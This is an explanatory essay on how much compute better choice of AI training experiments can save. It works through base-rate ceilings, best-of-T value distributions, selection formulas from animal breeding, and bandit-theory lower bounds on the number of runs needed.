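# Does choosing AI experiments better save compute by a limited factor or by a growing one?

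## What choosing experiments well saves, and four ways the saving can behave

In experiment selection, people, and increasingly AI systems, decide which ideas to test, in what order, and when to stop a test. This matters a great deal in AI research because an experiment there is usually a training run, in which researchers change the recipe for a model, train a model with the new recipe, and compare it with one trained the old way. Each run occupies specialised chips for hours or weeks, and this chip time, or compute, is expensive and scarce. Most changes turn out to be worthless, so a lab that could tell good ideas from bad ones before running them would learn much more from the same compute. Researchers disagree about how much more, and about whether the advantage would keep growing as the lab got better at choosing.

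Researchers need to run experiments even on programs they wrote themselves, because their intuitions about these programs often fail. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an example in its account of how Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, built a small language model called SmolLM3. Training on scientific papers does not produce a stronger model, even though they look like ideal material for a model that should be good at science. It can even make a small model worse, because the papers' style is so narrow.

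In the same project, the team ran more than 100 ablations, which are experiments that change one component and hold the rest fixed. Together with debugging, these took 161,280 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), compared with 276,480 for the training run that produced the finished model. Even the team's standard small test, on a model about a third of the final size, used eight chips for a day and a half, or nearly 300 GPU-hours.

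At larger companies, the final training run accounts for a still smaller share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, but the figures strongly suggest that these companies spend more on finding out what works than on training the final model.

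Most of what researchers try does not work. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that in March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent work on the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 experiments. The improvements were also small. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, and we cannot tell from this combined figure how many of them would help on their own.

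Part of the reason for so many failures is that the starting point is already good. Thousands of earlier experiments have refined the standard designs, so a random change is more likely to hurt than to help. Ideas also overlap. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published improvements in one small model. One of them, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, reduced the error by 0.019 when it was the only change. Averaged over combinations with the other four, its benefit vanished. (The model had to give up some capacity elsewhere to make room for the gate, so a gate on top of everything else might still help.)

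### Where selection fits

A lab can get more insights from a given stock of chips in three ways. It can run more experiments, learn more from each one by drawing conclusions that carry over to untested cases, or run experiments that are more likely to turn up something useful. Choosing experiments well falls under the third way. Researchers usually call this skill research taste, though they often use the term for learning from results as well.

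The three roughly multiply. Doubling the number of runs doubles the number of insights, and so does choosing useful runs twice as often. They also depend on each other, because people acquire taste mostly by seeing how experiments turn out, and their taste becomes outdated as the field changes.

So far, AI agents have mostly helped by increasing the number of experiments people can run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026, although its supply of compute had also grown. People there still judged which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar situation at another leading lab, where writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute, so the question becomes which experiments are worth running.

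### Three factors in the cost of an insight

An insight here means a finding that holds up and improves later AI systems or the understanding of them. The compute that a lab spends on each one is the product of three averages:

compute per insight = candidates tested per success × runs per candidate × compute per run

If one in 25 of a lab's ideas works, and the lab runs each idea four times to be sure of the result, it needs 100 runs for every insight. At 300 GPU-hours per run, that is 30,000 GPU-hours.

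Selection most directly affects the number of candidate ideas a lab tests per success. If the lab picks blindly, this number is the inverse of the base rate, the share of candidates that work when fairly tested. At a base rate of 4%, the lab tests 25 candidates per success. If it can spot half of the duds in advance without discarding any good ideas, the number falls to 13, and the compute used per success falls with it.

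The lab needs several runs per candidate because training is noisy, and a single run can make a useless idea look good. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds end up with different scores. The seed is a number that fixes the model's starting values and often the order of its data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the starting values changed.

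A poor estimate of the noise can also hide a good change. Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the measured effects, without repeating any runs, and got a figure about six times too high. With that estimate, only three of the five changes stood out from the noise. After Sengupta ran every combination a second time, a fourth did too.

A lab needs four times as many runs to detect an effect half as large. With the noise that Sengupta measured, one run with the change and one without are enough to reveal a gain of 0.019. The lab would need about 28 runs with the change and 28 without for a gain a tenth as large to be two standard errors above zero. Picking ideas with large effects therefore reduces the number of repeats a lab needs, as well as the number of candidates.

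The lab can also save runs by repeating only the most promising experiments. Suppose it screens its 25 candidates with one run each, then gives the best eight three more runs to confirm the results. It has then used 49 runs instead of 100, but it may have dropped the good idea after an unlucky first run. Labs already limit repeats in this way, and more strictly. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of training language models on artificial data before their main pretraining, most results come from single runs because one group of experiments alone used about a trillion tokens (fragments of text). Only the most important configuration was run with three random seeds. The main benefit appeared in all three runs, while a secondary one appeared in two and reversed in the third.

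The remaining factor is compute per run. Chips and software largely determine the compute needed for a run of a given size, and choosing experiments well doesn't change that. But a lab can choose how large a run to do and when to stop it. Hugging Face tested changes to SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens before committing to the full 11 trillion, so each test used less than a hundredth of the data. In the company's experience, a change that hurts a small run will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small run may not help a large one. Small tests are therefore better for ruling ideas out than for confirming them, though they can also wrongly rule out techniques that only start to work in large models.

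The formula gives every insight equal weight, though some matter far more than others. The essay *AI research is a max-performance domain* points out that a researcher can have tens of failed projects in a year and still succeed because of one seminal result. A lab with good taste might find no more insights than its rival and still be far ahead because it found the ones that mattered.

### Four ways a saving can behave

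If better selection saves compute, the saving could behave in at least four ways afterwards. The lab that needs 100 runs per insight can illustrate all of them.

A constant saving reduces the compute needed by a factor that doesn't change over time. In Sengupta's experiment, for example, he tested five changes together by running 16 balanced combinations twice each, so that every run counted towards all five comparisons. That took 32 runs. Testing each change separately with the same precision would have taken 96, with 16 for each change and 16 with no change at all. The drawback is that some joint effects become impossible to tell apart. A lab that adopted this design, always testing changes in groups of five, would go from 100 runs per insight to about 33. If its ideas later became twice as hard to find, it would need about 67 runs instead of 200, which is still a threefold saving.

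A capped saving grows with skill until it reaches a ceiling. As the lab gets better at choosing experiments, it might go from 100 runs to 50 and then to 20. But even with perfect foresight it would have to run the one good idea four times to confirm it, so the saving cannot exceed a factor of 25 unless the lab also finds a way to confirm results with fewer runs.

Even if the saving has a ceiling, it can still be large. The ceiling was 25 only because one idea in 25 worked. In a field where one idea in a thousand works, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 1,000.

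A size-dependent saving is larger when there are more candidates to search through. Suppose the lab's 100 runs test 100 possible values of a single setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model adjusts at each step, and that performance rises steadily up to the best value and falls steadily after it. The lab can compare two values, discard the worse one and everything beyond it, and repeat. If noise is negligible, 10 runs are enough to find the best of 100 values, a tenfold saving. For 10,000 values the same method needs 19 runs, so the saving grows to more than 500-fold without the lab becoming any more skilful. This depends on the candidates being arranged so that one result gives information about many others, which isn't true of a list of unrelated ideas.

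A saving compounds if it makes the lab better at choosing experiments, which leads to further savings. Suppose the lab can do 10,000 runs a year and needs 100 runs per insight, so it gets 100 insights in the first year. Suppose also that every hundred insights teach it enough about what works to halve the runs it needs per insight. The second hundred insights then take 5,000 runs, and the third hundred take 2,500. The lab doesn't need a new trick for each halving, because each one comes from what it learned in the previous round.

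These categories can overlap. For example, a saving can compound until it reaches a cap. The lab just described could halve its runs per insight four times, to about 6, but a fifth halving would take it below the 4 runs it needs for confirmation.

### When ideas get harder to find

The difference between these kinds of saving matters most if research gets harder over time. One reason to expect this is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose the share of ideas that work keeps halving, so that a lab that chose experiments no better than before would need 100 runs per insight, then 200, then 400. The table gives the runs per insight for that lab and for three labs that each start with a tenfold saving. One of the three keeps the same saving throughout. The other two learn from their results and cut their runs further each time the difficulty doubles, one by a factor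 of 1.5 and the other by a factor of 2.

| Doublings of difficulty | No saving | Tenfold, once | Tenfold, then 1.5 times per doubling | Tenfold, then 2 times per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 160 | 32 | 10 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 2,560 | 100 | 10 |

The one-off saving is used up after about 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10, and the lab is then back at 100 runs per insight. Learning at the slower rate postpones this to the eighth doubling, and learning at the faster rate avoids it. Even if a lab's skill compounds, the lab stays ahead only if that skill grows at least as fast as the difficulty.

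A lab that has "used up" a one-off tenfold saving is still ten times faster than it would have been without it, but it is no longer faster than when it started. It reaches this point quickly because difficulty rises with the number of insights found, and a faster lab finds them sooner. Suppose that difficulty doubles with every hundred insights and that the lab can still do 10,000 runs a year. Without the saving, the first four hundred insights take 15 years. With it, they take a year and a half, but the next hundred take 1.6 years, which is slower than the lab's original pace of a hundred a year. The saving therefore comes to nothing for someone who cares about the long-run pace of research, but it matters a lot to anyone concerned with the next two years, because the lab makes 15 years of progress in that time.

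### The case for a limited saving and the case for a growing one

People who expect a limited saving start from the fact that experiments have to be run, however well they are chosen. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents their argument fairly but does not accept it. The argument is that machine learning is empirical, and experiments take compute. A lab can surely use its compute somewhat better than it does now, but at some point it will have fully optimised its experiments, and after that more or cleverer researchers will not help much. Progress then slows because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

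A researcher from a leading AI company made this more specific in one of the five interviews behind Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The researcher thought that many people already choose experiments very well, that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose them, and that studying past experiments gives limited guidance about future ones. This is a serious argument, and it requires only that the remaining gains are finite while the difficulty keeps rising. Selection can still be very valuable under it.

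The opposite view is that if 24 ideas in 25 fail, even the best researchers must be far from predicting results as well as possible. Another of the interviewees thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth vastly more than the typical one. A better chooser would pick more of those few. AI systems might also acquire taste in ways that people cannot. They could review the entire research literature, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that they could develop research taste much more quickly than humans do. Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. If so, each experiment would both test an idea and give the system practice at choosing the next one.

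Much of the disagreement is about how much information past experiments carry about new ideas. If they carry little, there is too little to learn from, and the saving cannot compound no matter how intelligent the chooser is. If they carry a lot, a system that had seen every run in a large lab might be far better at choosing than anyone now alive, because a human career is a very small sample.

The estimates that Forethought collected do little to settle this. The interviewers asked how much faster experimental work would go if AI copies of a lab's staff spent more time designing experiments. Two of the five researchers gave figures between 10% and 15%, one said two to four times, and another said two to five times. The fifth expected a smaller boost than the one from eliminating all bugs, which that researcher put at 1.5 to 2 times. The sample is very small, and the interviews took place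 in March 2024, when AI agents could do far less research than they can now. The scenario also assumed that the copies were faster and more numerous than the staff they replaced but had the same skills. The estimates therefore cover the gain from more thinking with the same taste, and better taste could help a good deal more.

The answer matters for forecasts of software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. These systems could supply almost unlimited labour for writing code and proposing ideas, but each idea would still need experimental runs, and the chips limit how many runs are possible. More efficient software would help by reducing the compute each run needs. Otherwise, discovery could speed up only if each insight took fewer runs. If better selection offers a constant or tightly capped saving, progress will probably surge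 and then fade as ideas get harder to find. If the saving compounds faster than the difficulty grows, progress could keep accelerating without new chips, at least until the saving reached some cap. Forethought thinks AI might then go from human level to far beyond it in a few months or years, which would leave governments and everyone else very little time to prepare.

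## The most that better picking can save

Better picking can reduce the compute spent per insight, but not below the compute needed to test the good ideas themselves. How far a lab that picks blindly is above that minimum depends on how rare good ideas are and how much compute it takes to confirm them.

### A ceiling set by the base rate

Suppose a share p of ideas works, a screening test costs c, and confirming a promising idea costs v. Suppose also that screening is reliable, so that only ideas that work go on to confirmation. A lab that picks blindly screens 1/p ideas to find a good one and then confirms it, while a lab that picks perfectly screens one idea and confirms it:

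blind cost per success = c/p + v

perfect cost per success = c + v

If 2% of ideas work, screening takes 1 unit of compute, and confirmation takes 10, the blind lab uses 50 + 10 = 60 units per success and the perfect one uses 11. Perfect picking then cuts compute by a factor of about 5.5. If confirmation takes no compute, the figures are 50 and 1, and the factor is 50. The table gives this maximum saving for some other cases, all with screening at 1 unit.

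| Share of ideas that work | Confirmation costs 0 | Confirmation costs 10 | Confirmation costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 46 | 5.9 |
| 0.02% | 5,000 | 455 | 50 |

The last column matters because small runs often cannot confirm an idea. If 2% of a lab's ideas work, and confirming one takes a run a hundred times the size of the screening run, even a perfect judge of ideas would save the lab only a third of its compute.

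The most that better picking can save grows as good ideas become rarer, because the blind lab needs more and more units per success while the perfect lab needs 11 whether one idea in 50 works or one in 5,000. But a lab has to keep getting better at picking to benefit fully. Suppose it can rule out 90% of the duds at a glance without losing any good ideas, and confirmation takes 10 units. When 2% of ideas work, it uses about 16 units per success instead of 60, a 3.8-fold saving. When 0.2% work, it uses 61 instead of 510, an 8.4-fold saving. However rare good ideas become, the saving never passes tenfold, because the lab still has to screen a tenth of the duds.

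Good picking also saves less when a lab first screens ideas with little compute, since both reduce the compute spent on ideas that fail. The lab in the earlier example, where one idea in 25 worked, could save up to 25-fold because it ran every idea four times. If it ran each idea once and then ran only the winner three more times, blind picking would take 28 runs per insight and perfect picking 4, so better picking could save at most 7-fold.

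In practice, screening lets some duds through. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models the search for new drugs as a series of imperfect tests. Each test multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the share of good ones that pass, divided by the share of bad ones that pass. If 20 of 1,000 ideas work, and a test passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, then 16 good ideas and 49 duds get through, and the lab has to run confirmation tests on all 65. With the same compute per test as before, each success now takes 103 units, and perfect picking would reduce that by a factor of about nine instead of 5.5.

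### When some ideas are worth much more than others

So far, every success has counted as equally valuable. Suppose instead that ideas vary in value, and that a lab knows which of T random ideas is best and runs only that one. How much better is that idea than a typical one?

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a theorem that makes this easy to work out. After T random draws, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/T, for any continuous distribution. The best of T therefore lies near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/T, and we can solve for that value:

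- If values are uniform between 0 and 1, a draw exceeds x with probability 1 − x, so the best is about 1 − 1/T.
- If they are exponential with mean 1, the probability is e^(−x), and the best is about ln T.
- If they are normal, the probability falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the best is about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the mean.
- If they follow a Pareto distribution with index a and minimum 1, the probability is x^(−a), and the best is about T^(1/a).

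The next table gives the exact expected values. An average idea is worth 1, except in the normal column, which gives standard deviations above the average.

| Ideas to choose from (T) | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28.0 |

With uniform values, the best idea is never worth more than twice the average, and a lab that can pick the best of 10 already gets most of that. With exponential values, each tenfold increase in T adds about 2.3 times the average to the value of the best idea. With normal values, the best idea's value grows even more slowly. The best of ten billion draws is expected to be only 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, according to the technical note *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With Pareto values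 of index 2, each tenfold increase in T multiplies the value of the best idea by about 3.2, without limit. A lower index means a heavier tail and faster growth.

Whether the savings from better picking are limited depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very valuable ideas become rare. In *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025) model people choosing among many products and similarly find that the benefit of better information depends mainly on the tail.

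It is hard to find out which tail applies. The exponential and Pareto columns are almost the same at 10 draws, so a lab whose taste amounts to choosing the best of 10 could not tell from its average results whether ten times more taste would roughly double its gains or triple them. *Economic returns of research* describes returns as a power law, which is the Pareto case, but also cites work showing that a lognormal distribution with a large spread can look like a power law over a wide range. A value is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. Lognormal values have no ceiling either, but each further tenfold increase in T multiplies the typical best value by a smaller factor. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, that factor is 2.6 from 10 draws to 100 and 2.1 from 100 to 1,000.

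Jones uses patents to test whether ideas have a Pareto tail or a thinner one. With a Pareto tail, each new record beats the old one by a large proportion, so a constant number of records a year is enough for steady economic growth. With a thinner tail, the steps are smaller, so the number of records has to keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019, and a measure of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones takes this as support for thin tails. It is weak evidence about AI experiments, because changes in the law may have altered what a patent means, and inventions are very different from changes to a training recipe.

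The theorem also suggests one reason research gets harder. If an idea counts as working only when it beats everything before it, then after 500 random tries the base rate is about 1 in 500, and it keeps falling with every test.

### A simulation in which taste is a number of draws

At least one forecasting simulation defines research taste as best-of-T choice. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated working document, describes a simulation of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up their own development. The program creates a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency, a running time, and times for design, programming and analysis, which the program draws from lognormal distributions. A research team with taste T picks T experiments at random and runs the one with the highest expected gain per unit of serial time. When the experiment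 finishes, its gain multiplies the efficiency of the AI systems, and the better systems shorten every step of later experiments except the running time.

A team with a taste of 10 gets as much from one experiment as a team choosing at random would get by running ten and keeping only the best. But because the value of experiments is lognormally distributed, ten times more taste gives much less than ten times more progress. The distribution has no upper limit, but a team can't do better than the best of the 10,000 experiments in the pool. If the natural logarithm of the value has a standard deviation of 1, that experiment is typically worth nearly 50 times the median one.

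The rule also has less to do with compute than it appears to. Serial time seems to include only design, programming and analysis, though according to a footnote the choice would ideally account for other time too. A simulated team with excellent taste may therefore choose experiments that are quick to program but slow to run, which is sensible when researchers' time is scarce but much less so when chips are scarce.

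### Choosing with an imperfect predictor

The simulated team knows the expected gain of every experiment it looks at. Real researchers have to guess, and in this they resemble animal breeders, who choose parents by measurements that only partly reflect the animals' genes. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, gives a formula for the breeders' case that carries over to experiments:

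expected gain = correlation × selection intensity × spread

The correlation is between predicted and true values, and the spread is the standard deviation of the true values. The selection intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen candidates' average predicted value is above the average for all candidates. For normally distributed values, the intensity is 1.27 if the lab takes the top quarter and 2.06 if it takes the top 5%. If the lab takes only the best of T candidates, the intensity is the figure in the normal column above.

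Suppose that a lab's ideas don't change training compute on average, and that their effects have a standard deviation of 2%. If the lab runs the 5% of ideas it predicts will save the most, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, it saves an average of about 1.2% per idea it runs. With perfect predictions it would save 4.1%.

The lab can increase its gain by predicting better or by looking at more candidates, and predicting better usually helps more. Suppose it now picks the most promising of 100 ideas, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the results. Raising the correlation to 0.6 doubles the gain. Looking at 1,000 ideas instead of 100 adds only 29%, and doubling the gain this way would take more than two million ideas. But a correlation cannot exceed 1, so better prediction can increase the gain at most 3.3-fold for a lab at 0.3 and by only a quarter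 for a lab at 0.8.

Scannell and Bosley found much the same when they counted successes instead of adding up values. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of good candidates among those selected more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, screening more candidates barely helped. In one simulation, a tenth of the candidates were good and each candidate had to pass four tests in a row. The search needed 22 candidates for every good one it found when the tests had correlations of 0.9 with the truth and with each other, and about 739 when those correlations were 0.3.

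However, better predictions can mean having fewer candidates to choose from. In the breeding chapter's example, a breeder can take 500 measurements and must keep 50 animals. Measuring 500 animals once each gives an intensity of 1.75, while measuring 100 animals five times each gives only 0.79. If a fifth of the variation in single measurements reflects lasting differences between animals, the five repeats raise the correlation by a factor of 1.67, too little to offset the lower intensity. But if the breeder needs only five animals, the intensities are 2.67 and 2.06, so repeating the measurements is better. By the same reasoning, a lab that needs only a few excellent ideas should test each candidate more thoroughly, even if it tests fewer of them.

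Even a good predictor will usually miss the very best idea. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* reports simulations in which the correlation between two measures had to exceed 0.95 before the top candidate on one was also the top candidate on the other more than half the time. Another commenter rightly warns that such results may depend on the assumed distributions. If true values follow a Pareto distribution and prediction errors are normal, the best ideas are so much better than the rest that even a crude predictor can find them. If the errors have the heavier tail, the top-ranked idea will usually be one that the lab has badly overestimated.

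### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

These results assume a fixed pool of candidates, but good researchers also think of better candidates. *You can't skip exploration* divides taste into coming up with promising proposals, telling the better ones from the worse, and refining them. Better proposals raise the base rate. They cannot reduce the compute per success below c + v, since even a lab whose ideas always work has to test them, but they can be more valuable than anything in the old pool.

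The pool can also grow by recombination. Jones treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, which gives 2^N possible recipes. Because ln 2^N is proportional to N, the value of the best recipe grows in proportion to N if recipe values are exponentially distributed, and to √N if they are normally distributed. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the value of the best recipe, and thin tails no longer mean that progress slows down.

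However, someone has to find that recipe. Twenty ingredients make over a million recipes, and at 300 GPU-hours each, testing them all would take more than 300 million GPU-hours. Most of them would also be bad. When Paul Romer presented such calculations, George Akerlof, another economist, reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". A predictor that could rank recipes without running them would be very valuable if it stayed accurate for untried combinations.

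If the pool of ideas is fixed, the lab may eventually test all of them. Besbes and colleagues show that when there is one item for each person and every item gets taken, better public rankings change who gets which item but not the average benefit. Similarly, if a lab will eventually test every idea in its pool, ranking them well only lets it get the best ones sooner, though that may still be worth a lot.

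The calculations also treat ideas as independent, but real ideas overlap, as in Sengupta's experiment. The forecasting simulation multiplies the gains together, although according to the notes in *Pseudocode for the model*, one improvement can strengthen, partly replace or supersede another. Overlap makes a large pool less useful. If the values of any two ideas have a correlation of 0.5, the best of T normal draws is only 71% as far above the average as it would be with independent ideas. But overlap also helps a lab to pick, because testing one idea gives information about related ones, so the lab can get closer to the floor of c + v, which doesn't change.

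The blind lab's 49 failures per success may not be entirely wasted either, because researchers learn taste from results. *Research is exploration* says they can learn it from other people's results too. Some of the compute spent on failures therefore improves later choices, so the formula overstates the gain from avoiding them. If a lab never runs the ideas it dislikes, it also can't find out when it was wrong to reject them. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues describe this problem in medicine in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, where the candidates that early tests reject never reach patients. A lab could check its judgement by testing a few rejected ideas at random, but those runs would also use compute.

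Finally, confirming an idea may take less compute in future, which would lower the floor and raise the ceiling. Suppose again that 2% of ideas work and that confirming one takes 10 units of compute. If Sengupta's method of testing five changes together cut this to a third, blind picking would use 12 times as much compute as perfect picking, instead of 5.5 times. If the lab could confirm ten good ideas in a single 10-unit run, the ceiling would be above 25. That run would show only whether the ten ideas helped as a group, which they could do even if one was harmful. The lab would need more runs to find the harmful one.

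## What bandit theory says cannot be saved

The floor of c + v takes the compute for each test as given. But when results are noisy, a lab has to repeat tests. It could, for example, run every idea five times, or run each idea once and repeat only the promising ones. Bandit theory gives the minimum number of runs that any such scheme needs.

Bandit theory is named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, that pay out at random with different averages. Here each arm is an idea, and each pull is a training run with a noisy result. In the version called best-arm identification, the player wants only to name the arm with the highest average, regardless of the winnings along the way. The player's strategy determines which arm to pull next, when to stop, and which arm to name. It must name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true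 averages are. The sample complexity is the average number of pulls this takes. Doing many runs at once cannot lower the minimum sample complexity, because a strategy that does one run at a time could make all the same choices.

### Why small gaps take so many runs

Suppose one idea scores Δ higher than another on average, and single runs scatter around these averages with standard deviation σ. The mean of n runs scatters by only σ/√n. To tell which idea is better, the lab has to get this scatter well below Δ, so n has to grow in proportion to σ²/Δ².

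Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove that no strategy can avoid this. Suppose a lab is testing 25 ideas, and idea 7 is not the best. In a second possible world, idea 7 is slightly better than all the others, and the other 24 are unchanged. The lab must name the best idea with probability at least 1 − δ in either world. Only idea 7's results differ between the two, so the lab has to run it enough times to tell which world it is in.

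The evidence in an average run is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions of results differ. For normally distributed results with equal noise, it is Δ²/(2σ²). The lab needs total evidence of at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), for any δ up to 15%, which gives

runs of each idea ≥ (2σ²/Δ²) × ln(1/(2.4δ))

Δ is the gap between a losing idea and the best one or, for the best idea, its lead over the runner-up. The bound for the whole search is the sum of the bounds for each idea.

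At δ = 5%, the logarithm is 2.12. The lab therefore needs at least 4.2 runs per idea on average if the gap equals the noise, and 38 if the gap is a third of the noise. For 25 ideas, it needs at least 106 runs in the first case and 954 in the second. At 300 GPU-hours each, 954 runs would take about 286,000 GPU-hours, more than Hugging Face used for the final training run of SmolLM3.

The number of runs needed rises slowly with the certainty required. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% makes errors 50 times rarer but takes less than three times as many runs. The bound also doesn't constrain tests of large effects. The extra gate that Sengupta tested had an effect about five times the noise when it was the only change, and the formula then gives less than one run. Many runs are needed when a lab is looking for small improvements, which are probably most of what remains in a heavily refined training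 recipe.

### What better allocation can save

This first bound considers one imaginary world at a time. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, get a sharper one by considering all of them together:

expected runs ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

1/T* = max over w of [min over λ of Σ wₐ d(μₐ, λₐ)]

Here wₐ is the share of runs that goes to idea a, μₐ is its true average, and λ is any set of averages for which a different idea would be best. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between results with idea a's true average and results with its average in λ, and kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the evidence required, about 2.65 at δ = 5%. For any choice of shares, some alternative is the hardest to rule out. The best shares maximize the evidence per run against that alternative, and they make all the rivals equally hard to rule out. For normally distributed results,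 T* is between one and two times the sum of the 2σ²/Δ² terms in the simpler bound.

We can use this to see how much a lab gains by distributing its runs well. The table gives the minimum number of runs for 25 ideas at δ = 5%, first with the runs shared equally among the ideas and then with the best shares.

| How far the 24 losing ideas trail the best | Equal shares | Best shares |
|---|---|---|
| All by as much as the noise | 265 | 184 |
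| One by a third of the noise, 23 by as much as the noise | 2,385 | 320 |

When all the losing ideas are equally bad, the best split of runs among the ideas saves only 30% compared with an equal split. It gives 17% of the runs to the best idea and about 3.5% to each of the others. When one rival is close to the best idea, the best split cuts the number of runs by a factor of seven. An equal split would give every idea 95 runs, but only the top two need that many, and about six are enough for each of the rest. A lab that drops bad ideas early already has most of this saving.

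The lab can't calculate the best shares in advance because it doesn't know the true averages. Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, estimates them as it goes. After each run, it works out which shares would be best if the current estimates were correct, and runs the idea that is furthest below its share. If any idea has had fewer than roughly √t of the t runs so far, the method runs that one first, because otherwise an unlucky early result could eliminate the best idea for good. It stops when the evidence that the leader beats each rival exceeds a threshold, which rises slowly with the number of runs.

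As δ approaches zero, the average number of runs that Track-and-Stop needs approaches the theoretical minimum. This guarantee doesn't cover ordinary error rates, but Garivier and Kaufmann also ran simulations at δ = 10%. They included a much simpler racing method, which runs every remaining idea once per round and drops any that have clearly fallen behind. With the same kind of evidence threshold, it needed nearly as few runs as Track-and-Stop. More sophisticated schedules may therefore save little more.

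### When the budget is fixed

Many teams get a fixed amount of compute and have to name their best idea when it runs out, whereas the lab so far could keep going until it was sure. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, measure the difficulty of this problem by H, the sum of 1/Δ² over the losing ideas. If a lab with T runs knows H in advance, it can get its chance of error to fall roughly as e^(−T/H). If it doesn't know H, then for any strategy there is at least one problem on which the chance of error falls only as e^(−T/(H log K)), where K is the number of ideas. On that problem, the lab needs about log K times as many runs to be equally sure.

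The factor arises because the lab must decide how to spread its runs before it knows how close the ideas are, and it can't add more runs later. The natural logarithm is 3.2 for 25 ideas and 7.8 for 2,500, so the factor grows slowly. The proof's constants are very loose, so these figures show only how the factor grows, not how many runs a real lab would need. The factor also applies only to the hardest problems, which have many ideas close to the best. On those, a simple method called Successive Rejects, which drops the worst remaining idea at the end of each phase, is as good as possible up to constants.

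### When there are always more ideas

An AI lab rarely has a list of 25 ideas from which it must find the very best. It has more ideas than it could ever run, and it is happy with any that works. Suppose that a share π of them are good, that each good idea beats the rest by ε, and that we measure ε in units of the noise. Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam (2018), in *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs*, show that the number of runs then has to be at least, up to constants,

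1/(πε²) + ln(1/(πδ))/ε²

The first term is the cost of finding a good idea. The lab has to look through about 1/π ideas to come across one, and rejecting each dud takes about 1/ε² runs. The second term is the cost of confirming it. If 4% of ideas are good and the margin equals the noise, the terms are 25 and about 6. If 0.2% are good, they are 500 and about 9, so nearly all the runs go on finding. (This assumes that a confirming run is no larger than a screening run.)

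The permitted error δ doesn't appear in the first term. A lab can drop an idea on weak evidence, because at worst it loses a good one and has to wait for the next. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, use a rule of this kind. Their rule is to keep testing an idea as long as the results so far favour "good" at least as much as "bad", and to take a new idea as soon as they don't, so most duds get only a few runs.

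*The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (Malloy, Tang and Nowak, 2012) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. The table shows this bound for normally distributed results with a 5% chance of error, and leaves out the runs needed for confirmation. The last column is roughly the factor a lab saves by deciding after each run whether to continue with an idea, instead of giving every idea the same number of runs.

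| Share of ideas that are good | Minimum runs, margin equal to the noise | Minimum runs, margin a third of the noise | Saving from deciding run by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20 | 176 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 41 | 368 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 84 | 752 | 3.9 |
| 0.2% | 851 | 7,658 | 6.2 |

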